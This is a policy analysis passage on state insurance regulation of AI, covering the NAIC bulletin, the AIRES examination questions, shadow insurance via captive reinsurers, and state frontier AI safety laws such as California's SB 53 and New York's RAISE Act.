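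The duties come from other statutes. The NAIC's model act on claims settlement forbids insurers to refuse payment without a reasonable investigation, whether an adjuster or a computer makes the decision. The bulletin also makes it harder for insurers to plead ignorance, which matters because the model act lets a commissioner suspend the licence of an insurer that knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law.

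In 2014, Maryland used a bulletin this way against price optimization, which can mean charging customers more because they seem unlikely to shop around. The state's insurance department said the practice broke the existing ban on unfairly discriminatory rates, and other states issued similar bulletins. In *Suckers List* (2020), Maddy Varner and Aaron Sankin of The Markup reported that Maryland had rejected an Allstate pricing plan as discriminatory. The department could reject the plan because insurers had to file their prices. Insurers do not file claim decisions in advance, so regulators usually discover a faulty claims model only after it has affected customers.

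### Challenging a bulletin

To create a new duty, a state agency generally has to propose a rule, take public comments and adopt the rule under a power that a statute grants. It can issue guidance without these steps because guidance does not bind anyone. The Uniform Law Commission's 2010 model act on administrative procedure requires an agency that relies on guidance against someone to give that person a fair chance to contest it. State laws vary, but if a department fined an insurer only for lacking an AIS Program, in a state where only the bulletin calls for one, the department would probably lose a challenge to the fine.

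An insurer could object at three points:

- It could refuse a request during the examination and argue that the statute does not cover it. This puts its licence at risk if it is wrong.
- It could supply the records, then dispute the draft examination report in writing and ask for a hearing. It would argue that the finding cites the bulletin but no statute.
- It could ask a court to rule that the bulletin is really a regulation issued without the required procedure. Californians call this an "underground regulation".

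Formal rule-making solves the procedural problem, but the commissioner still needs the legal power to issue the rule. In 2017 the California Supreme Court upheld a regulation that treated incomplete estimates of a home's rebuilding cost as misleading, because the unfair practices statute let the commissioner define such practices. In 2022 a Washington judge struck down the commissioner's temporary ban on credit scores in insurance pricing, because a state statute allowed insurers to use the scores and the commissioner could not override it by regulation.

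### What examiners ask in AIRES

On August 31, 2026, the NAIC presented version 5.0 of AIRES, its four-exhibit question set on insurers' AI. States can choose whether to use it, and regulators are told to cite their legal authority when they request information. According to the document, its questions about the AIS Program are not meant to create new requirements.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
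|---|---|
| A: extent of use | The number of AI systems in each of 12 areas, from marketing to reinsurance, and of models that affect customers directly or have a material financial effect; also a model inventory and an explanation of how it rates risk |
| B: AIS Program | Either a narrative or a checklist, covering matters such as board reporting, independent testing, vendors, complaints and notices to customers |
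| C: high-risk models | Answers to 15 questions on each model, including its version, vendor, limitations, test results and last test date, and any regulatory action over its use |
| D: data | The source and use of 24 types of data, including race, income, social media, voice analysis and aerial images |

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if an insurer's AI is limited or low-risk. In the checklist version of Exhibit B, the insurer must give the document and page number for each procedure, so the examiner can check each "yes" against the text.

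Insurers set the criteria for a high-risk model, which gives them some control over how closely examiners look. They are supposed to rate a model's risk before accounting for their own controls, so they cannot call a dangerous model safe merely because an employee reviews its output. But the draft defines this "inherent risk" as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. It also tells insurers to consider materiality, the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the company's finances.

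Those definitions work better for examining an insurer's solvency than for investigating a customer's complaint. Suppose an insurer with a surplus of $1 billion sets its materiality threshold at 5% of that, or $50 million. If an error in its claims model leads it to wrongly deny 500 payments of $4,000 each, customers lose $2 million, which is 4% of the threshold. The insurer might rate the model as moderate risk and leave it out of Exhibit C.

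Version 5.0 gives examiners two ways to catch this. First, they can set the threshold themselves. Second, the model inventory, which earlier versions only implied, must state each model's risk rating and its effect on consumers, so an examiner who disagrees with a rating can still ask about that model. The second method works only if someone checks the ratings when reading the inventory.

### Sharing answers and keeping them secret

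An insurer that has already answered a question for any state's department can say so, and the new examiner "may" accept the earlier answer if it is still current. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted explicit permission for insurers to send the same submission to several states. This request is reasonable for a general description of a company's governance, but less so for models or data that differ by state.

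The NAIC promises confidentiality only as far as the requesting state's law provides it. Examination statutes usually protect working papers, but some states in the AIRES trial sent the questions as a questionnaire outside an examination. A regulator who does that needs another legal basis for demanding answers and keeping them confidential. Insurers who are unsure whether their answers will stay confidential could give shorter ones, particularly about their models' weaknesses.

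### The 2026 trial

The trial began in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida took part without having issued the AI model bulletin, which illustrates how little examiners' powers depend on the bulletin. Before the trial, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were set to participate. Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) reports that states mostly questioned insurers based within their own borders.

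The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) set out a plan for the regulators to compare notes monthly, but they ended up meeting nearly every week. Some used the questions in examinations they had already scheduled. For questionnaires sent separately, Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised companies to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners looked at later.

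On September 17, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was widening the trial. Version 5.0, due for public comment that month, has new guidance on machine learning and separate columns for generalized linear models (GLMs), the statistical formulas behind much insurance pricing. In July, the life insurers' association had asked the NAIC to leave GLMs out, arguing that they are transparent and that regulators already know them well. It cited the European insurance regulator's conclusion that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model.

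That conclusion justifies treating a GLM differently from a chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving GLMs out of questions about governance, because even a simple formula can use a ZIP code that stands in for race. Counting GLMs separately seems a fair compromise, since an examiner who sees that an insurer uses nothing more complicated can decide to ask fewer questions.

Industry got several smaller changes. Version 5.0 defined "AI Model", removed an unused term about harm to consumers, and narrowed the "other" category in Exhibit A, as the association had asked in its July letter. The association also called Exhibit D burdensome and "of limited regulatory value" and wanted it removed or limited to high-risk systems, but regulators kept it. They also kept a definition of AI systems broad enough to worry insurers that use fixed formulas.

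The NAIC planned a 30-day comment period on version 5.0, then a 14-day period on version 6.0, before considering version 7.0 at its fall meeting in November. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether the members had adopted version 7.0 at that meeting.

### A worked example: a vendor's claims model

A hypothetical home insurer buys a model that estimates roof damage from aerial photographs and recommends whether to pay. In one year, the insurer denies 2,000 claims on the model's recommendation. Its home state has issued the NAIC's model bulletin on AI and enacted the NAIC's model acts on examinations and claims. After complaints rise, the state's insurance department opens a market conduct examination.

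1. In Exhibit A, the insurer reports one claims system containing a model with a direct effect on customers. That is enough for the examiner to continue.
2. For Exhibit B, it supplies its AIS Program and marks the pages on vendors. It adds the checks it made before buying the model and the contract, including any right to audit the vendor.
3. For Exhibit C, it gives the model's version, states whether the model decides claims or only advises an adjuster, and attaches test results. Useful tests would compare the model's estimates with roof inspections, including inspections of the types of roof common in that state.
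4. In Exhibit D, it names the supplier of the photographs and discloses whether the model also uses location or weather data.
5. The examiner then reads a sample of 100 denied claims to see whether anyone investigated them properly.

What follows from a gap in the records depends on which law requires the missing item.

| What is missing | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| An AIS Program | Weak controls and a reason to look further, but no breach of statute by itself |
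| Test results that the vendor will not release | The insurer cannot show that the model works, and remains responsible for the denials |
| Records that the insurer has but refuses to hand over | A breach of the examination law, with the licence at risk |
| Signs of a reasonable investigation in the claim files | A breach of the claims law, if it is frequent or flagrant |

If 12 of the 100 files show no reasonable investigation, the examiner would probably treat this as a general business practice, because the NAIC's handbook for market conduct examiners uses a 7% error rate as its benchmark for claims. The model claims act allows penalties of up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total. For flagrant violations, the limits are $25,000 and $250,000.

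The 12 files could therefore bring a fine of $12,000. If the same rate held across all 2,000 denials, there would be 240 violations, and the fine would be capped at $100,000. Suppose half of those 240 claims were valid and worth $8,000 each. The insurer would have kept $960,000 that it owed, far more than even the maximum fine for flagrant violations. Some states set higher penalties, but in a case like this the more important remedy is making the insurer reopen the claims and pay the valid ones.

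An insurer that had tested the model against inspections might have found the errors before the examiner did. The lack of an AIS Program would therefore have made a violation more likely, although it did not produce the one in this example.

### The enforcement record

Neither the AI model bulletin nor Colorado's regulation has yet led to a widely reported penalty against an insurer over its AI. The NAIC's August 2026 papers on the AIRES trial describe regulators' questions and companies' feedback, but no violations or fines. This is not surprising, because the trial was meant to improve the questions.

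Regulators may be enforcing the rule even when no public record shows it. Examiners' working papers are generally confidential, and departments settle many problems informally. A published order may cite a failure to investigate claims without mentioning the software that caused it.

The rules are also new. New York's cybersecurity regulation took effect in March 2017, and the state's financial regulator did not file its first charges under it until July 2020. That case, against First American Title Insurance, ended in a $1 million settlement in 2023. On the same timetable, the first charges under Colorado's AI regulation of November 2023 would come around March 2027. They may well take longer, because a data breach gives a regulator an obvious event to investigate, whereas customers may never know that a model overcharged them.

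Cases brought by people other than insurance regulators suggest that existing laws can apply to AI. In 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included failing to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects. Earnest is not an insurer, but the state relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws. In 2023 a federal judge allowed part of *Huskey v. State Farm* to proceed, without deciding whether claims-screening software had delayed payments to Black homeowners, as the lawsuit alleged.

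The NAIC could make insurance enforcement easier to judge without exposing companies. Exhibit C already includes questions for insurers about fines, consent orders, informal agreements and other actions over each model. Regulators could publish yearly totals of the examinations that covered AI, the models they reviewed and the corrections they ordered. A lack of penalties would mean very little if regulators had examined only a handful of models, but few corrections across hundreds of models would be some evidence of compliance, or of weak tests.

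### California's solvency rule

In 2026 California adopted the Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation, which requires insurers to assess how AI, climate change, cyberattacks and other developments could affect their financial strength over the coming decades, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Insurers must consider the effects on their operations, investments and underwriting, and report to the insurance department on how they are preparing. Companies that write more than $50 million in direct premiums a year nationwide face additional requirements.

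An insurer that files no assessment has plainly failed to comply, so regulators can check this duty more easily than a promise to use AI responsibly. The quality of an assessment is harder to judge because a forecast covering decades cannot be tested soon. The rule is also about the insurer's survival, and a pricing model that overcharged one group might improve the company's finances, so it would not necessarily appear in the assessment as a problem.

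California is separately considering how insurers' use of AI affects customers. In November, its insurance department announced a survey of insurers on governance and vendors, with answers due on December 30. A workshop on December 15 is to cover fairness, privacy and human oversight. Insurance Journal reported that the department would use both to decide whether more safeguards were needed.

### Signs that a rule binds only on paper

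Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC in August 2026 that two companies can have the same AI policy but very different governance in practice. When asked how they control AI, insurers most often say they have a "human in the loop". Imsirovic had heard this mainly in conversation and had seen little documentation of it.

A human reviewer can be a weak safeguard. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim its software marked for denial. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. An examiner could settle much of such a dispute by asking how long reviewers spent on each case and how many recommendations they overturned.

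Examiners need different evidence for AI systems that act on their own. Imsirovic cited research by the UK's AI Security Institute that found tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of AI agents' tool use to 65% over 16 months. An insurer can make a model riskier without changing it by giving it wider permissions, such as the ability to issue payments. A record of the model's version would not show this, so examiners also need to see what the system is allowed to do and whether staff have tested a way to stop it.

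These signs suggest that a rule on AI has little practical effect:

- Every company attests that it complies, and the regulator never checks the attestations against company records.
- Companies choose which of their systems count as high-risk, and no examiner ever changes a rating.
- The regulator has postponed the required test several times, or has never written it.
- Monitoring produces alerts, but nobody has ever limited, corrected or switched off a model because of one.
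- Reviewers almost never overturn the software, and no one has checked whether it is right that often.
- A company that breaks the rule saves more than the largest penalty, and does not have to repay its customers.

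## Stopping firms from choosing the weakest state

A company can sometimes avoid a state's rule by moving to another state. Whether an insurer can do this depends on the subject of the rule. Solvency rules, such as how much money an insurer must set aside, are mostly set by its home state, and other states generally defer to that state if it is accredited. Rules on prices, sales and claims depend on where the customer is. An insurer that moved its legal base from Colorado to Iowa would have a new solvency regulator, but it would still have to follow Colorado's rules on premiums when insuring someone in Colorado.

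Insurers have therefore had the most to gain from weaker solvency rules, and they can use them without moving the whole company. Since the early 2000s, life insurers have shifted hundreds of billions of dollars in obligations to reinsurers within their own corporate groups. Many of those reinsurers are in states and countries that require less money to back the policies.

### How an insurer moves its obligations

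In January 2000 the NAIC adopted a model regulation, known as Regulation XXX, that sharply raised the reserves life insurers must hold for new term policies, which pay out only if the customer dies within a set period. A 2003 guideline did the same for some universal life policies, which can last a lifetime. In 2002 South Carolina began letting life insurers set up captives, reinsurers that take on obligations from their own group. Captives could use GAAP, the ordinary accounting rules for American companies. GAAP usually produces much lower reserves than the statutory accounting that regulators require of companies that sell policies.

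Koijen and Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, measured how far this practice spread. Their *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"* (2016) illustrates it with a small balance sheet:

1. An insurer starts with $10 in bonds and no obligations.
2. It sells policies for $100. Statutory accounting requires a reserve of $110, although GAAP would require only $90. The insurer's equity (assets minus obligations) falls to zero.
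3. It pays a captive $100 to take over the policies. The captive puts $90 of bonds in a trust and keeps $10 in cash. It also gets a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay up to $20, to cover the difference between the two reserves.

| | Insurer's assets | Insurer's reserve | Insurer's equity | Captive's assets | Captive's reserve | Captive's equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
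| After selling the policies | $110 | $110 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After the reinsurance | $10 | $0 | $10 | $100 | $90 | $10 |

The group still has $110 in assets and owes the same claims. If statutory accounting applied to the two companies together, their equity would still be zero, but each now reports equity of $10. The captive can pay its $10 to the parent company as a cash dividend. The two companies then have $100 to back policies for which the home state had required $110.

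If the claims eventually cost $90, customers lose nothing. If they cost $105, the trust runs out and someone has to draw $15 on the letter of credit. New York's regulators later found widespread use of letters that the parent company had guaranteed, so the money would ultimately have to come from the same group.

The state that hosts the captive has little reason to object. Koijen and Yogo explain that it gains jobs and tax revenue and does not directly bear the risk. If the captive fails, the obligations return to the insurer. If the insurer also fails, guaranty associations in the states where it sold the policies pay its customers. Twenty-six states eventually passed some version of a captive law. Vermont required captives to have only $250,000 in equity. Captives' accounts were confidential, even from regulators in other states.

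### How much moved, and what it did

Koijen and Yogo used insurers' annual filings from 2002 to 2012. They counted a reinsurer as a "shadow reinsurer" if it belonged to the same group as the insurer, had no AM Best rating and was not subject to the capital and reporting rules of the insurer's home state. Obligations held by these reinsurers grew from $11 billion to $364 billion over the decade. The 78 companies that used them in 2012 had about half the market and transferred to them 25 cents of every dollar insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

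South Carolina and Vermont received 19% of the reinsurance within groups in 2012, up from almost none in 2002. Over the same period, the share going to Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands rose from 9% to 46%. None of these places made similar gains in reinsurance between unrelated companies, which suggests that groups chose them for their capital and tax rules rather than any special skill in reinsurance. The study could not separate the capital motive from the tax motive.

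Shadow insurance probably made life insurance cheaper. Koijen and Yogo estimated that without it, the average company using it would have charged 10.4% more, and the industry's yearly sales would have been $6.8 billion, or 7%, lower. To estimate this, they assumed that the practice affects a company's costs but not customers' willingness to buy from it, which is plausible because few customers would have known about the captives.

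The risk is harder to measure because outsiders could not see most captives' accounts. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives had no equity under statutory accounting and that the obligations they took on were as risky as those the insurer kept. Under those assumptions, the average insurer using captives was 3.5 times as likely to default over ten years as its rating implied, and the industry's expected loss was $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the state guaranty funds could pay.

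Accounts that Iowa released for eight captives support the first assumption. Six had significantly negative equity under statutory accounting, and the eight together were $2.7 billion short in 2014. But eight captives in one state may not be typical, and the estimate is sensitive to the method. Harrington (2014) reports that an earlier draft put the expected cost of insolvencies as high as $70 billion. The price and risk estimates also cannot be compared directly, because the first assumes that credit ratings already reflect the risk of shadow insurance and the second assumes that they do not. Koijen and Yogo concluded that public data could not show whether the practice merely offset inefficient rules or left the industry less safe.

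### New York's investigation and the industry's defence

New York's financial regulator, Ben Lawsky, could demand information that the economists lacked. He questioned all 80 life insurers based in the state and found that 17 had moved $48 billion of obligations to affiliates elsewhere, the Associated Press (2013) reported. The companies had not disclosed parent guarantees behind $38 billion of these obligations, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers’ Use of ‘Shadow Insurance’ Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013). Lawsky called the competition between states a "regulatory race to the bottom" and proposed a national moratorium on new deals of this kind.

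New York had stopped approving such deals for its own insurers in October 2011, but it could not stop other states from approving them. It could demand the information only from insurers based in New York, although people there also buy policies from companies based elsewhere. The NAIC's members did not take up the moratorium, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Publicity from the investigation did have some effect. Financial Advisor's *New York Faults Life Insurers In Regulatory 'Race to Bottom'* (2013) reported that MetLife's chief executive said the investigation had been an important factor in the company's closer look at its offshore reinsurer.

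The captive industry replied that regulators supervised captives closely and that the disputed reserves were redundant, meaning larger than the claims would ever require (Dankwa 2013, *Captive Industry Defends Life Reinsurance Deals*). Captive International's *Much ado about captive life reinsurance* (2015) added that New York had itself approved many of the structures it condemned. New York's report cited no case of an unpaid claim.

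The defence is fairly strong for term life insurance. Even Koijen and Yogo describe GAAP reserves as closer than statutory ones to the expected cost of the policies, and the NAIC later replaced the old formulas with principle-based reserves. However, if a formula sets reserves too high, regulators can openly lower the requirement for every insurer. Captives lowered it only for groups that could afford to set one up, and 443 companies in the 2012 data did not use shadow reinsurers. Redundant reserves also cannot explain the growth in annuity reinsurance within groups, from $91 billion in 2007 to $197 billion in 2012, because Regulation XXX does not apply to annuities.

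### The 2014 guideline

The NAIC's first national standard for these deals was an actuarial guideline, AG 48, which it adopted in December 2014 and which took effect two weeks later. Until then, states had no uniform way to calculate the "economic" part of a reserve, the part an insurer expects to need, and no common rule on which assets had to back it (Buchich, Rahill and Shaw 2015).

Under the NAIC's revised *Actuarial Guideline XLVIII* (2016), an insurer calculates this part with a method from the Valuation Manual. Safe assets such as cash and listed bonds must back it. Letters of credit and securities issued by the insurer's own group don't count. If the method gave $95 in the balance-sheet example, the captive would need $95 in such assets instead of $90. A letter of credit could still cover the other $15 if the commissioner accepted it.

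AG 48 works well against relocation because it puts the duty on the company that sold the policies, so moving the captive from Vermont to Barbados makes no difference. If any insurer in the group has a deal that breaks the standard, that company's actuary must give a qualified opinion on its reserves, which is in effect a formal warning to the regulator. The actuary may also ask a senior officer to certify that the company has not designed a deal "to exploit a perceived ambiguity" in the guideline.

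The guideline could also take effect quickly. Existing rules already let commissioners specify how actuaries test reserves, so the NAIC did not have to wait for fifty legislatures to act. When a state adopts a model law and regulation on the same subject, they replace the guideline in that state.

But the guideline was narrow. It left out policies issued before 2015 that were already in a captive deal, so most of the $364 billion probably stayed under the old terms. It covered only the life policies whose reserves the NAIC had raised, so it excluded annuities. It also exempted several classes of reinsurer, including some large, well-capitalized companies outside the group. Deloitte (2015) reported that New York voted against it and that Rhode Island's commissioner shared some of New York's concerns.

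### The move offshore

Annuities have since become the main worry, and much of the business has gone abroad. Bermuda's long-term reinsurers managed $1.52 trillion in assets in September 2025, and more than 80% of the business passed to them came from the United States, according to Araullo (2026), in *US Treasury joins scrutiny of $1.52 trillion Bermuda reinsurance market*. The $1.52 trillion includes deals between unrelated companies, so it is not directly comparable with the $364 billion. AG 48 may have encouraged some of the move abroad by not covering annuities, but annuity reinsurance was already growing before 2014.

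The NAIC responded in August 2025 with another guideline, AG 55 (Mayer Brown, 2025). An insurer that has transferred annuities or similar business to a reinsurer must now test whether the assets backing that business, including those the reinsurer holds, would produce enough cash to pay customers. Fred Andersen, a Minnesota regulator, said the guideline was limited to disclosure as "a concession to industry", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline*. A bad result would lead to a conversation with the company, and any outliers would probably be referred to the home state's regulator.

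Peter Gould, an annuity owner who had joined the regulators' calls, complained that lobbyists were mounting a "full-court press" to weaken the project (InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators wave off criticism, adopt reinsurance asset-testing guidance*). New York abstained when the drafting group voted.

The disclosures soon proved useful. About 80 insurers filed their first reports in the second quarter of 2026. Willkie Farr & Gallagher report that business passed to reinsurers outside US rules came mostly from newer, fairly small annuity companies that offered customers aggressive interest rates. These deals tended to produce larger cuts in the assets companies had to hold. Regulators stressed that these were observations, not conclusions, but in August the NAIC's financial committee said "immediate action is needed" and ordered two changes to the life insurance capital formula for the end of 2027.

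One change would make insurers hold extra capital in case they had to take obligations back from an offshore reinsurer. In the balance-sheet example, an insurer whose captive failed would recover the $90 trust but have to record a $110 reserve again. Without the letter of credit, it would be $20 short, which is twice its equity. The other change would raise the capital charge for relying on reinsurers with weaker credit ratings, according to Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026).

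The first change would apply only to reinsurance outside "reciprocal jurisdictions", the places whose supervision the NAIC trusts most. Bermuda has had that status since 2020, but the Cayman Islands lack it. Kent (2026) reports in *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules* that Cayman's reinsurers asked the NAIC to reconsider. Their objection is understandable, since a charge based on location treats a strong Cayman reinsurer worse than a weaker one in Bermuda and gives groups a reason to move deals from Cayman to Bermuda. The second change avoids this because it is based on the reinsurer's financial strength.

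### Senator Warren and the home-state regulator

In September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC whether state regulation was keeping up with insurers' growing investments in private credit (loans that do not trade on public markets). Her questions followed news of a federal investigation into insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of Guggenheim Partners. The companies had disclosed that they should have labelled more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

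The NAIC replied on September 24 that its recent changes were the normal work of adapting standards to the market and did not reflect "an insurance regulatory vacuum". It listed a stricter definition of a bond, a power to challenge private credit ratings and more reporting on private investments. When Warren asked about action on the two insurers under investigation, the NAIC referred her to Delaware's insurance department.

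The NAIC can fairly say it is improving the rules, but Warren was also asking whether anyone had applied them. On that question, the NAIC had to defer to a single home state, although the insurers' customers live in many. A day earlier, Marc Rowan, the chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, had criticized Delaware for missing the mislabelled loans and warned that states may loosen solvency rules to attract insurers. Apollo owns a competing annuity company, so Rowan had an interest in stricter treatment of rivals. Nevertheless, the same incentive to attract insurers drew states into the captive business.

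### Which AI rules a company could escape

AI rules on insurers' treatment of customers mostly depend on the customer's state. Colorado's regulation applies to an insurer's business in Colorado wherever the company is based, so an insurer could not avoid it by moving to another state. But an insurer could still benefit from a lenient home state if states came to rely on one another's AIRES examinations, as they do on financial ones, to check compliance. Vendors without an insurance licence are harder to regulate, whether rules depend on the customer's state or the company's home state.

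Outside insurance, the clearest case of an AI company moving to avoid a state's rule involved testing. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber put the cars on trucks and took them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The move worked because Uber could test its cars in any state, but it would not have helped Uber sell rides in San Francisco.

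Companies have also predicted that a law would drive firms out of a state when its wording gave them little reason to leave. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because it might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, correctly answered that moving offices would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody knows whether companies would have left anyway.

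A threat to leave is more credible when a state's power depends on a company's presence. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. That dispute was about the state's oversight of charities, but a law covering only developers based in California would give them reason to make the same threat.

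Firms can avoid size thresholds by reorganizing on paper. Suppose a duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a group earning $800 million puts its training work in a subsidiary that earns $50 million by licensing models to the parent. If each company's revenue is counted separately, the duty doesn't apply to the subsidiary. Lawmakers can prevent this by counting the whole group's revenue, much as AG 48 holds an insurer accountable for deals elsewhere in its group. They can also put a duty on whoever offers the model to the state's residents, so that the company selling the model is responsible for how its affiliate trained it.

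### When companies follow the strictest rule everywhere

A strict state can also raise standards elsewhere if companies find it easier to follow one rule in every state. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), law professor Anu Bradford describes how EU rules spread this way and argues that it happens only when the market is too large to abandon and the product is costly to split into versions.

A company often decides whether to follow a strict state's rule everywhere by comparing the cost of doing so with the cost of a separate version for that state. Suppose it sells a hiring tool to 1,000 employers, 100 of them in the strict state, and a separate version would cost $100,000 a year. If compliance costs $80 a year per employer, extending it to the other 900 costs $72,000, so the company saves money by following the strict rule everywhere. If compliance costs $200 per employer, extending it costs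 $180,000, so keeping two versions is cheaper. If the 100 employers bring in less than it costs to serve them lawfully, the company will leave the state.

Insurers usually keep separate versions for different states, because they already set prices state by state. For example, they leave credit scores out of car insurance prices in the few states that ban their use, but still use them elsewhere. Under New York's Appleton Rule, a life insurer licensed in the state must substantially follow New York law in other states too. Many insurance groups responded by selling in New York through a separate subsidiary, so that the rest of the group did not have to comply.

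The evidence from AI is mixed and consists mostly of single cases. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and Texas has a similar law. When Google released an app feature in 2018 that matched selfies with museum portraits, it left out both states. Clearview AI, a New York facial recognition company, could not avoid the Illinois law so easily, because it had collected photographs from across the internet. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

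Google could switch off a feature by location, while Clearview would have struggled to identify and remove every Illinois resident. The same difference should matter for other AI rules. A developer can show a notice only to users in one state, but training a second version of a large model for that state would be expensive. Rules on training and testing are therefore more likely to change what a company does nationwide than rules on notices or prices.

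When California requires a developer to publish a safety plan, people in every state can read it. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such plans before California required them, so the plans' existence does not show that the law raised standards elsewhere. Researchers could learn more by comparing the plans from before and after the requirement took effect, and by checking whether companies that had never published one began to do so.

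## AI laws outside insurance: which spread, stalled or changed

Since 2024, and within ten months of one another, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Over the same period, laws meant to stop AI from discriminating when it helps make hiring, housing or lending decisions have mostly failed. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024 but replaced it two years later, before it took effect.

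### How a pledge became a duty

The safety plan began as voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September (White House, 2023). The companies promised to test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could do. They did not promise to set out in advance what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

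At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it would measure, how much risk was too much and how it would respond. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several companies missed the deadline, and nobody could penalize them for it.

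The European Union linked a similar promise to a statute, the AI Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signing gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies. The code works somewhat like the NAIC's bulletin, because the binding force comes from the law behind it, although the EU law, unlike the laws behind the bulletin, was written for AI.

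The table follows the framework promise from one text to the next.

| Text | Developers covered | Duty | Starts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Those that signed | Publish a framework | February 2025 | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Signatories with the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Write and follow a framework, and give it to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
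| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Write, follow and publish a framework | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same, but "in detail" | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, as the Senate passed it | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2028 | Same as New York |

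An "operation" is a single arithmetic step in training a model. The American threshold is ten times the European one, but the penalties differ much more. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### California's template

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the California Legislature described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

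Legislators openly based the law on existing company practice. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. These include the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

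The definition of "catastrophic" covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

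The $500 million revenue threshold counts the whole corporate group, affiliates included.

The framework duty meets most of the test for a binding rule because a large developer can breach it and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The weakest part is the authority to check compliance. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but the act does not give it examiners who could visit a developer and compare its framework with its records. Insurance departments can make this kind of check on insurers.

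The law also lets each company decide how demanding its framework will be. A developer that fails "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can owe a penalty, so promising less reduces its legal risk. Publication limits this problem somewhat, because researchers and customers can compare frameworks and see when a company weakens its own. But a company that does so only has to publish the new version with a justification, and the state cannot reject it.

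Under SB 53, developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties, including publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the act sets no fine for it. New York and Illinois copied this gap.

### New York's rewrite

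New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's law. The bill was stricter, prohibiting developers from releasing a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowing fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise. She signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

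The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the fines by 90%. They also dropped coverage of "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. They widened the law in one respect, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

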